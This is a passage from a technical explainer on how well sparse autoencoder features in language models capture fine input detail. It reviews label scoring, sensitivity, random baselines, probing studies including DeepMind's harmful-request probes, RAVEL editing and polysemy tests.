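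The vaguer label can even score higher than the exact one. If five of the Hull passages name only the local hospital, a judge given the exact label might miss them and score 95%, while one given "medical scheduling" would still score 100%. Gao and colleagues similarly criticized an earlier score for depending too much on whether a label covered the text where the feature fired and too little on whether it also covered other text.

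Near-miss distractors would fix the test of the label, but a high score still wouldn't mean the feature tracks a detail. A feature that fires on all medical scheduling is correctly labeled "medical scheduling" and would pass both tests. An SAE made entirely of topic features could therefore get a perfect score.

### What happens when the labels face harder tests

A harder test is to write new text that fits a feature's label and check whether the feature activates. He et al. tried this on a feature with the existing label "third-person singular verbs", and the new texts did not activate it. Their own explainer identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles.

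Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that does such experiments automatically. It starts with four candidate explanations of a feature, writes text to test each one, measures the feature's response, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. One feature of Qwen3-4B had a label about negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". (This feature came from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE.)

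For Gemma 2 2B, Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with those from Neuronpedia's usual method, using GPT-5 for both. "Predicts" measures how well a label predicts the feature's response to held-out text, and "triggers" measures how often text written from the label activates the feature.

| Layer | Predicts, usual label | Predicts, SAGE | Triggers, usual label | Triggers, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
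| 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

With only ten features per layer, the individual figures are rough. But from layer 7 onwards, the new labels were much better at triggering features and only slightly better at predicting them. We would expect this if the usual labels were too broad and the prediction test mostly failed to detect it.

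Labels can also fail to distinguish the features of a single SAE. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features whose labels all related to coffee. The researchers chose categories of words to fit each label and measured how all five features responded. If the labels had been right, each feature would have responded most to its own category, but no such pattern appeared.

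In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. They found that Neuronpedia's labels varied substantially in reliability, and kept only those that seemed coherent, specific and well supported by the examples. With equal amounts of training data, the new descriptions agreed with the strictest selection of these labels for 49% of features at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B and 20% at layer 53. This agreement doesn't show whether the new descriptions are more exact than the labels, because the labels were inferred from examples.

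### One label, many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often labels were shared among 722 features that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The features came from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, so 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns".

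A feature's label left 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it was, as much as in a choice among about seven equally likely features. The experts had recorded some of the missing information in their notes, where they wrote that particular "plural nouns" features fired in algebra or in scientific contexts.

The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for someone reading the features of one layer. McCann pooled features from two models and many layers, and we would expect several layers to each have a feature for plural nouns. The most common labels also nearly all concern grammatical number, so the collection isn't a random sample of features. Still, some collisions occurred within one site of one model, including ten features labelled "she" and nine labelled "he".

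McCann's proposed remedy is a discrimination score, which tests a feature's label on near misses. For each feature *g* that tends to fire on the same texts as feature *f*, the test pairs a text on which *f* fires but *g* doesn't with a text on which *g* fires but *f* doesn't. A judge sees *f*'s label and picks the text that matches it better. A label that describes both features equally well scores about 0.5, no matter how accurately it describes *f*.

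With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score, and McCann has not yet tried it on an SAE. It also takes its near misses from the SAE's dictionary. If an SAE had a feature for appointments in Hull but none for appointments in York, Leeds or anywhere else, the test might never include the passage with the other city.

*CE-Bench* (2025) runs the model on two contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each feature's activation over each story and takes the largest difference for any feature as its contrastive score, which requires no labels or judge. If the stories differed only in the city, this would test for detail, but a large difference would show only that some feature responded to the change.

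*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests for both false positives and false negatives. A language model guesses what pattern of wording a feature detects, writes texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases reasoning texts to remove the pattern. For the Hull feature, the equivalent would be texts that mention Hull but no appointment, and texts about an appointment in Hull that don't name the city.

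### How often do features miss their own pattern?

A label can accurately describe the texts on which a feature fires even if the feature fails to fire on similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how common these misses are.

Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activated each feature. They kept 15 passages per feature and cut each to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts that shared the passages' consistent traits and varied about as much as the passages did. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. The prompt didn't include the feature's label, because in early trials adding it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because labels were sometimes too general or imprecise.

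A low result could mean that the new texts were bad imitations. Human judges compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. At least one of the researchers was among the judges, but the blinding and the small gap are strong evidence that bad imitations don't explain most of the failures.

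For the 1M Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these were sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, 23 on at most a fifth, and eight on none. Three of those eight may have failed to fire because the new texts began with the triggering words and so gave the model no context. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

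Wider SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65k and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tried, and it remained after they adjusted for how often features fire. At a given width, SAEs with more active features per token were more sensitive.

These averages leave out many of the features most relevant to fine detail. To be included, a feature had to have 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which excludes features that fire less than about once in 130,000 tokens. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its shortened examples. Filtering removed 51% of the features at 65k and 79% at 1M.

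The second rule would exclude a feature that recorded, at the full stop, whose appointment had moved. The ten tokens before the full stop go back about as far as the date, and Maria's name comes earlier. A shortened example would therefore leave out the name the feature depends on, and the feature would probably not fire. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors common features and simpler ones that don't need a long context.

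Sensitivity also says nothing about false alarms. A feature that fired on every token would have a sensitivity of 1.

### What can a reader infer from silence?

Suppose Maria's appointment is equally likely to be in Hull or York, and a feature for appointments in Hull never fires by mistake. If it fires, the appointment is in Hull. If it doesn't, the probability that the appointment is in Hull anyway depends on the sensitivity, *s*:

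$$P(\text{Hull} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.86, typical of the 1M SAEs, there is a 12% chance that the detail is present when the feature doesn't fire. That chance rises to 33% at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 44% at 0.2, so a feature's failure to fire can be hardly any evidence that the detail is absent. An auditor who searched a million records for Hull appointments using a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss four in five of the appointments.

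When a feature for Hull doesn't activate on a text about Hull, other features may still encode the city. A more specific feature, such as one for appointments at a particular Hull hospital, may activate instead (feature absorption), or several broader features together may identify the city.

### Features that are missing altogether

Interpretability scores and sensitivity are averaged over the features the SAE has, so neither average drops if the dictionary has no feature for Hull. Experiments on artificial data are one of the few ways to see which features are missing, because the experimenter knows all the true features.

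On the artificial data described earlier, three of the four types of SAE missed more than 90% of the true features, including nearly all the rare ones. A feature counted as missed if no SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more of the moderately common features but lost some of the most common ones.

The main exception is TopK, which recovered features almost perfectly when all of them were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on active features for every sample, which makes it harder for training to find other ways to reconstruct the data. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial benchmark in which some specific features can fire only when a more general one does. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest SAE direction was 0.64 for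 TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

TopK's advantage may not extend to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs were no better than the other types at beating the partly random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues built next.

### Can partly random SAEs get good scores?

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and handicapped some of them in one of three ways:

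- *Frozen decoder*: every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights stay random, so the pattern of texts that excites each feature is fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

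With an average of 160 active features, a normal BatchTopK SAE had an interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen version had 0.88. The soft-frozen version was also competitive at editing facts in the model (0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE) and somewhat worse when a single feature had to identify a known property of a text (0.66, compared with 0.72). Highly rated features from the handicapped SAEs had labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A feature with such a label can score highly even though the label doesn't specify which quantity the text contained.

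Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs, and recommend comparing any new SAE with the three baselines.

Normal SAEs did better than random ones in most of the paper's own significance tests, so the result is weaker than "random SAEs do as well as real ones". In these tests, based on three training runs each, normal SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for identifying properties and 20 of 30 for editing. Interpretability was measured in only one run.

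The soft-frozen SAE also isn't very random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of exactly matching a given true feature. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so being able to reach 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning.

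More importantly, the interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. The frozen-encoder SAE is therefore the fairer test of this score. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still a lot for features whose firing patterns come from random weights.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) includes a related comparison using an ablation test, which measures how much removing features affects the model. A trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1, but beat one with a soft-frozen decoder by a factor of only 1.19. According to the paper, most of the benefit of training comes from the encoder, and the size of the remaining gap depends on how tightly the decoder is frozen.

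It also reports that, after training, the directions of an unconstrained SAE had a median similarity of 0.23 to their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues had suggested that SAEs might learn mostly by slightly adjusting random directions, because similarities were still near 0.8 after a tenth of the training. The two papers trained different SAEs, but the lower figure suggests the directions can move a long way later in training.

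*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs could also get high scores when trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though their features didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAEs from a different starting point. One likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can respond to one word, and a label naming that word will predict the feature's activations well. Such a feature does track a detail of the input, but only one already visible in the text. The paper proposes checking whether features reappear across training runs, which a label score doesn't measure.

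### Are features better than single neurons?

If these scores are so easy to pass, do SAE features improve on what they replaced? In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma Scope features with single coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's activations, which they call neurons.

They first found the 80 most active neurons or features for each category in a dataset, then measured the overlap between categories. Four parts of speech shared about 38% of their top neurons but 18% of their top features in a 16k SAE. The overlap was even lower in a 65k SAE.

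Two categories can share a feature that responds strongly to one and weakly to the other, so Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full range of strengths. For a neuron or feature, let *p*ᵢ be the distribution of its strengths on category *i*, let *p̄* be the average of these distributions over all *k* categories, and let *H* be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The separability is

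$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the strengths look the same in every category and 1 if they never overlap. The averages were:

| Categories | Neurons | 16k SAE | 65k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Subjects of news stories | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 14 types of encyclopedia entry | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
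| Types of named entity | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The improvement is large, but the scoring rule may exaggerate it. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a perfect score of 1 whenever all of a feature's activations come from one category. A feature that fired on only one text in the dataset would qualify, but a neuron would not, because its activation is almost never exactly zero. Sparse training normally produces rarely active features. The neurons are also a weak baseline, since the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

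A practical test by Fereidouni and colleagues supports the advantage. They turned down activations typical of one type of named entity to try to make the model worse at recognising that type without affecting the others. With the 65k SAE, accuracy on the target type fell by 51 percentage points more than accuracy on the other types, compared with a difference of 8 points when they used neurons.

These categories are much coarser than the details in Maria's sentence. A feature that fires on every place name and one that fires only on "Hull" would both have a separability of 1 when separating places from people.

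## Can a specific fact about the input be read off the features?

One way to find out whether a code holds a fact is to train a classifier to extract it. Suppose we collect a thousand sentences about rescheduled appointments, half of them with Hull as the destination, and record the model's activation at each full stop. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

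$$P(\text{destination is Hull} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and we then test the probe on new sentences. The other half of the collection should include plenty of sentences about moves *from* Hull. Otherwise the probe can succeed just by detecting that Hull was mentioned, and we wouldn't learn whether the features encode the destination.

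### What a gap between two probes means

The same classifier can take feature strengths as its input instead of the activation. In sparse probing it gets only *k* features, usually the ones whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples:

$$d_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\;\text{yes}} - \bar{f}_i^{\;\text{no}}\,\right|$$

In the invented four-feature code for Maria's sentence, the two features for northern England differ by 1.4 and 1.7 between the two directions of travel, and the other two don't differ. A sparse probe with *k* = 2 would pick the two northern England features.

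If a probe on the activation finds the destination and a probe on all the features can't, the encoder has probably lost it. There is another possible explanation, which is that a probe with 16,384 inputs and a thousand training sentences has overfitted. One way around this is to probe the reconstruction, which has only as many numbers as the activation. The decoder is linear, so

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{dec}^{\top} w) \cdot f(x) + w \cdot b_{dec}$$

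and anything a linear probe can read from the reconstruction is also available, in principle, to a linear probe on the features. The reverse isn't true. The encoder's thresholds let a probe on features draw some distinctions that no weighted sum of the activation can, so a feature probe may occasionally win without the code containing anything extra.

If a probe on all the features recovers a detail but a probe on five of them doesn't, the features contain the detail, but it is spread over more than five of them. Published studies often compare probes on a few features directly with probes on the original activation. If the few features do worse, the autoencoder may have lost some of the detail, spread it over more features, or both.

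### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They assembled 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a place is in Texas or whether one sentence logically follows from another, and probed layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, with widths of 16k, 131k and 1M and the highest L0 available at each width. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features.

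Their hypothesis was favorable to SAEs. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them has less opportunity to latch on to accidents in the training data. That should matter most when the data are poor, so they made the data poor in three ways:

- *Scarce data*: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Imbalance*: between 5% and 95% of the examples are positive.
- *Noisy labels*: up to half the training labels are flipped at random.

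For scarce and imbalanced data, the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. With and without the SAE probes, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then used it on the test set. This is stricter than reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test set, where some would win by luck. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy, so for noisy labels they compared one SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression.

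On average, SAE probes gave no improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. With plentiful clean data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions and did slightly worse overall. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

Performance also rose with the number of features on almost every dataset, usually fairly smoothly and without a jump at some small *k*. If one or two features captured each property, performance would level off early.

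### Do details suffer more than topics?

The average over all 113 datasets mixes details with topics, but Kantamneni and colleagues also published individual scores for 60 of them. They score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table lists some of the more topic-like questions first, then some that need finer information. The SAE has an L0 of 408, and the sparse probes use 128 features. "Anywhere in the text" means the probe receives each feature's highest strength on any token.

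| Question | Activation, last token | Features, last token | Features, anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this code written in C? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Is this document about colon cancer? | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Is this news story about politics? | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.973 |
| Is this news story about entertainment? | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| Is this headline about Iran? | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.998 |
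| Is A the answer to this arithmetic question? | 0.979 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| Does this sentence answer this question? | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.859–0.909 |
| Is this claim about the physical world right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| Are these two statements logically independent? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 |

(In the row on answering a question, 0.909 is the score for the highest strengths and 0.859 is the score when the probe receives each feature's average strength instead.)

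At the last token, scores on four topic questions fall by 0 to 0.018 when 128 features replace the activation, while scores on most of the other questions fall by 0.03 to 0.07. The division between topics and details is rough. Fixed phrases such as "living room" and "credit card" are arguably details, yet their scores barely fall. Another topic question, about digestive diseases, falls from 0.618 to 0.563, though even the activation did badly on it. These gaps also don't show whether the information is lost or spread across more than 128 features.

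The last column separates two kinds of detail. The headline about Iran presumably names the country, and a feature that fires on the name is easy to find if the probe has access to every token. By the last token, less of that information is available in the 128 features. In contrast, no single word settles whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model has to compare them, so the result is available only after it has processed both. Taking each feature's highest strength makes these scores worse because it discards where in the text each feature fired. For the same reason, a probe on the highest strengths would have trouble distinguishing "from Leeds to Hull" from "from Hull to Leeds".

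Access to all tokens also explains an apparent success for SAEs. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, while last-token SAE probes did so on 2.2%. When the ordinary probe could also use every token and learn which ones to attend to, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

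### One good feature, one bad label

Some single features do very well. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best feature in a 131k SAE with an L0 of 114 and had GPT-4o label it:

| Property | AUC of the best feature | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| mentions a living room | 0.999 | specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| is in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
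| is in the United Kingdom | 0.978 | professional roles, locations and organizations |
| plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams, players and terms |
| is male (historical figures) | 0.892 | female individuals, especially pronouns and names |
| is an actor | 0.830 | well-known actors and film personalities |

One feature is nearly enough to tell whether a place is in Italy, but its label would make a person think of academic papers. No improvement in the probe would let someone recognize this detail from the label.

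A feature can also score high by responding to something other than the property being tested. One feature, labeled as mathematical and programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news categories. It also scored 1.000 at identifying short texts, and the researchers concluded that it was separating the news categories by length. Another feature scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's and fired mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and people's with a space.

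The living-room feature detects the English phrase more than the room. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature responded most to English and not at all to French. Across eight datasets with changes of this kind, including translations and altered spellings of names, SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the activation.

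### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that had helped to build Gemma Scope, reached a similar result on a single task. They tried to detect whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful, and they designed the task so that recognizing the topic would not be enough. Some prompts contained a harmful request but asked the model only to count the words in it, which made the prompt harmless without changing the alarming text. Others put a harmful request inside a jailbreak, wording meant to trick the model into complying.

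The team trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, while the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using five or more features came close to the ordinary probe on prompts like those in training but transferred less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

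The original chat SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, which might have explained why their features did worse than the ordinary probe, so the DeepMind team continued training SAEs on chat data. The best single feature improved considerably and in some cases came close to the probe, but it never matched it.

To measure how much information the SAE loses, this study also compared probes on the SAE's reconstruction with probes on the original activation. The reconstruction probes generally did slightly worse, so the SAE discarded some of the activation's information about harmful intent, but most of it was still in the code. Single features did worse still, and this larger gap must come mainly from how the SAE divides the information among its features.

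The team gave two possible explanations for this. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case the SAE is working properly and the probe is learning the mixture. Alternatively, the model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. These findings, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to put less work into SAEs.

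### Is sparse probing a fair test?

Marks, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of *SAEBench*, objected to the conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into human concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that assumption could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

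Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, acknowledged that the probing result was only one reason he changed his mind. He still thought a clear performance gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts, although he would have accepted a small one.

Another commenter on the post suggested why it might not have. The model's concept of harm may overlap almost completely with the benchmark's but differ in borderline cases. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels learns the benchmark's concept, while an SAE, trained without labels, would learn the model's. That concept is arguably more interesting, but the SAE would score lower on the benchmark for learning it.

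Marks's objection is strong against the claim that sparse probes *should* win, but it matters less for input detail, because a city name or a date has no alternative version that the model might represent instead. If the city can be identified as Hull from the activation but not from five features, someone inspecting those features can't learn that it was Hull, whatever the reason.

### What SAEBench's probes ask about

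*SAEBench* includes sparse probing as a standard test, with 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They cover people's professions, product categories and sentiment in reviews, the language of a document, programming languages and news subjects. None of them involves identifying a name, a date or a number. The benchmark also averages each feature over all the tokens in a text of up to 128 tokens, which dilutes anything that appears only once.

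Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the benchmark on SAEs they trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens, the best single feature classified 70% to 82% of texts correctly. According to *SAEBench*, the best single coordinate of the residual stream classifies about 65% correctly.

Tasks like these don't require much understanding from the model either, because for many subjects telling the words apart is enough. In *SAEBench*, probes on Pythia-1B were 94% accurate, and they were still 84% accurate when the model's weights were random.

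### Changing one fact about a city

A probe shows that a fact is present in the code, but not that the model uses it or that the features keep it apart from related facts. RAVEL, a test from 2024 that *SAEBench* adapts, checks both by editing. It uses cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. To change the country of Paris, it works like this:

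1. Run the model on text about Paris and text about Tokyo, and encode the activation at the last token of each name.
2. Choose a subset of features, and overwrite their strengths for Paris with their strengths for Tokyo.
3. Decode the edited code, put the result back into the model, and let it complete sentences such as "Paris is in the country of".

If the chosen features encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The *cause* score measures how often the intended fact changes, the *isolation* score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average. The choice of features to overwrite is learned from 7,000 examples, and the edits are scored on another 3,000.

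An edit that does nothing scores about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, while an edit that turns Paris entirely into Tokyo scores about 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both average about 0.5, so the useful range of the combined score starts there. At the high end, a method that learns its own directions from labeled examples reaches 0.87.

For their fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues report these scores:

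| Type of SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48–0.68 |
| BatchTopK | 0.57–0.62 |
| JumpReLU | 0.57–0.63 |
| Matryoshka | 0.56–0.62 |

The three newer types therefore score about a sixth to a third of the way from 0.5 to 0.87. The ReLU scores vary more because the ReLU SAEs differ more in how many features are active per token. The worst had 84, while the best had about 1,900, which is not sparse for vectors of 2,304 numbers.

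The test can overwrite any number of features, so spreading a country over fifty features wouldn't lower the score by itself, but mixing country with language in the same features would. The low scores suggest that such mixing is common, although damage from the reconstruction could also contribute, because the edited activation omits the SAE's error. The activation itself scores 0.87, so it allows a much cleaner separation.

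RAVEL covers the attribute, one of the five levels of detail in Maria's sentence. It tests facts about Leeds that the model learned in training, such as which country the city is in, rather than facts stated in the input.

### Two senses of one word

Words with several meanings can test whether features capture detail that comes from context. "Appointment" can mean a visit to a clinic or the act of giving someone a job, and a feature that fires on the word in both cases does not distinguish the two meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair share a word, and in half the pairs its meaning differs. For example, astronauts walk in outer "space", and someone has a "space" between his teeth.

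For each sentence, the test records which feature fires most strongly at the shared word. The SAE is right if the strongest feature differs between sentences exactly when the word's meaning does. Most experiments used GPT-2 Small, and by default the SAEs were trained on sentences from the same source as the test.

Wider SAEs generally did better, up to a point. Specificity, the ability to assign different features to different meanings, improved in deeper layers, even though reconstruction usually gets worse there. It was also higher for SAEs on the attention output than for those on the MLP or the residual stream. This makes sense, since attention is the component that brings in information from the rest of the sentence.

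The most striking result is that ReLU SAEs beat JumpReLU SAEs, which beat TopK SAEs, although the newer types reconstruct better at a given sparsity. That ranking uses the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many same-meaning pairs get the same feature (recall), and how many of the pairs with the same feature have the same meaning (precision). F1 is a poor guide to whether an SAE separates meanings. Take an SAE that has one feature for each word and ignores context entirely. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so

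$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

An SAE could give different features to every pair with different meanings, but also to half of the pairs with the same meaning. It would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and the same F1. The ranking may partly reflect how readily each type of SAE gives different features to any two sentences, whether or not their meanings differ.

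PS-Eval also looks only at the strongest feature, so it can miss distinctions that the code contains. Suppose the strongest feature at "space" represents the word itself, and the second strongest represents astronomy in one sentence and teeth in the other. The code distinguishes the two meanings, but PS-Eval counts an error. Its results therefore measure whether the strongest feature represents a word's sense, and don't establish whether the code as a whole does.

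### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these tests begin with a property that someone has already named. In reply to criticism of the DeepMind results, Nanda distinguished three hopes for SAEs: that they would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He wrote that his team had tested the second and third, and that the first "remains promising", though it is a weaker claim on its own. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues for separating these two uses.

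Some evidence for the position comes from the same studies that found shortcomings in SAEs. Early in the DeepMind project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so any probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team fixed the data and doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. The fix also helped the linear probes, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs.

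Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but did not always match the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Many of the sentences where the two differed, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical but labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences that the vote identified as mislabeled, the single feature did better than both a 128-feature probe and a probe on the activation, which had learned some of the labeling mistakes along with the rule.

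However, an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When the researchers listed the sentences where logistic regression's predictions differed most from CoLA's labels, they found the same kind of error. They also found the full-stop problem in the ChatGPT data by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at what activated it. The practical advantage of SAEs here is that the features and their labels already exist.

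Marks thinks the emphasis on unknowns is too narrow. He would put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability on unknowns, and more on cases where people know what they want to find or remove but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier of professions that relies on gender. With an SAE, a person can read the feature labels and switch off the gender features without any examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so he says the task is easier than he had thought.

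If SAEs are mainly useful for discovery, then anyone who already knows they want to detect Hull, and can collect labeled examples, is better off training a probe on the activation. An SAE is for people who don't know in advance what to look for. They depend on the feature labels, which can be wrong, as when a feature for Italian places is labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The successful discoveries also involved question marks, full stops and bad grammar, which each recur across hundreds of texts. The researchers found them by comparing one group of texts with another. Maria's destination appears in only one sentence, so there is no second group to compare it with. A reader has to work from a single list of features and hope that one of them is both specific enough and correctly labeled.

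## Do the features record who did what to whom?

Suppose the code at the full stop of Maria's sentence contained ideal, correctly labeled features for "Leeds", "Hull" and "moved". A reader still couldn't tell which city she moved to, because "moved from Hull to Leeds" would activate the same three features.

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: a network that represents several things at once also needs some way to represent which goes with which. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain it with the sentence "cats chase dogs". If a model represents a sentence by adding up one vector per word, then

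$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats})$$

and both sentences get the same vector. An SAE's reconstruction is also a sum. The features' strengths could still carry the difference, as in the invented four-feature code, but not in a way that the labels would explain.

### A feature for each word in each role

An ordinary SAE can solve the problem with features for a word in a particular role, such as "Hull as the new location". With *W* words and *R* roles, it needs up to *R* × *W* of these features. If each of 1,000 cities could be the old or the new location, that is 2,000 features, an eighth of a 16k dictionary. For 30,000 words in 20 roles, it is 600,000. Most of these would fire very rarely, and rare features do little to reduce the average squared error.

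The sparsity penalty favors a single feature for a combination of properties when the combination is common enough for the autoencoder to learn one, since one active feature adds less to the penalty than two. The "blue square" features that Grindrod discusses are of this kind, and they help with binding. If a text mentions a blue square and a red circle, separate features for the two colors and two shapes don't show which shape is blue.

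*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that some features correspond to whole propositions. A feature for "moved from Leeds to Hull" would be enough to identify Maria's destination, but for this one kind of sentence, a dictionary would need 999,000 features to cover every ordered pair of 1,000 cities.

### How a model could do it more cheaply

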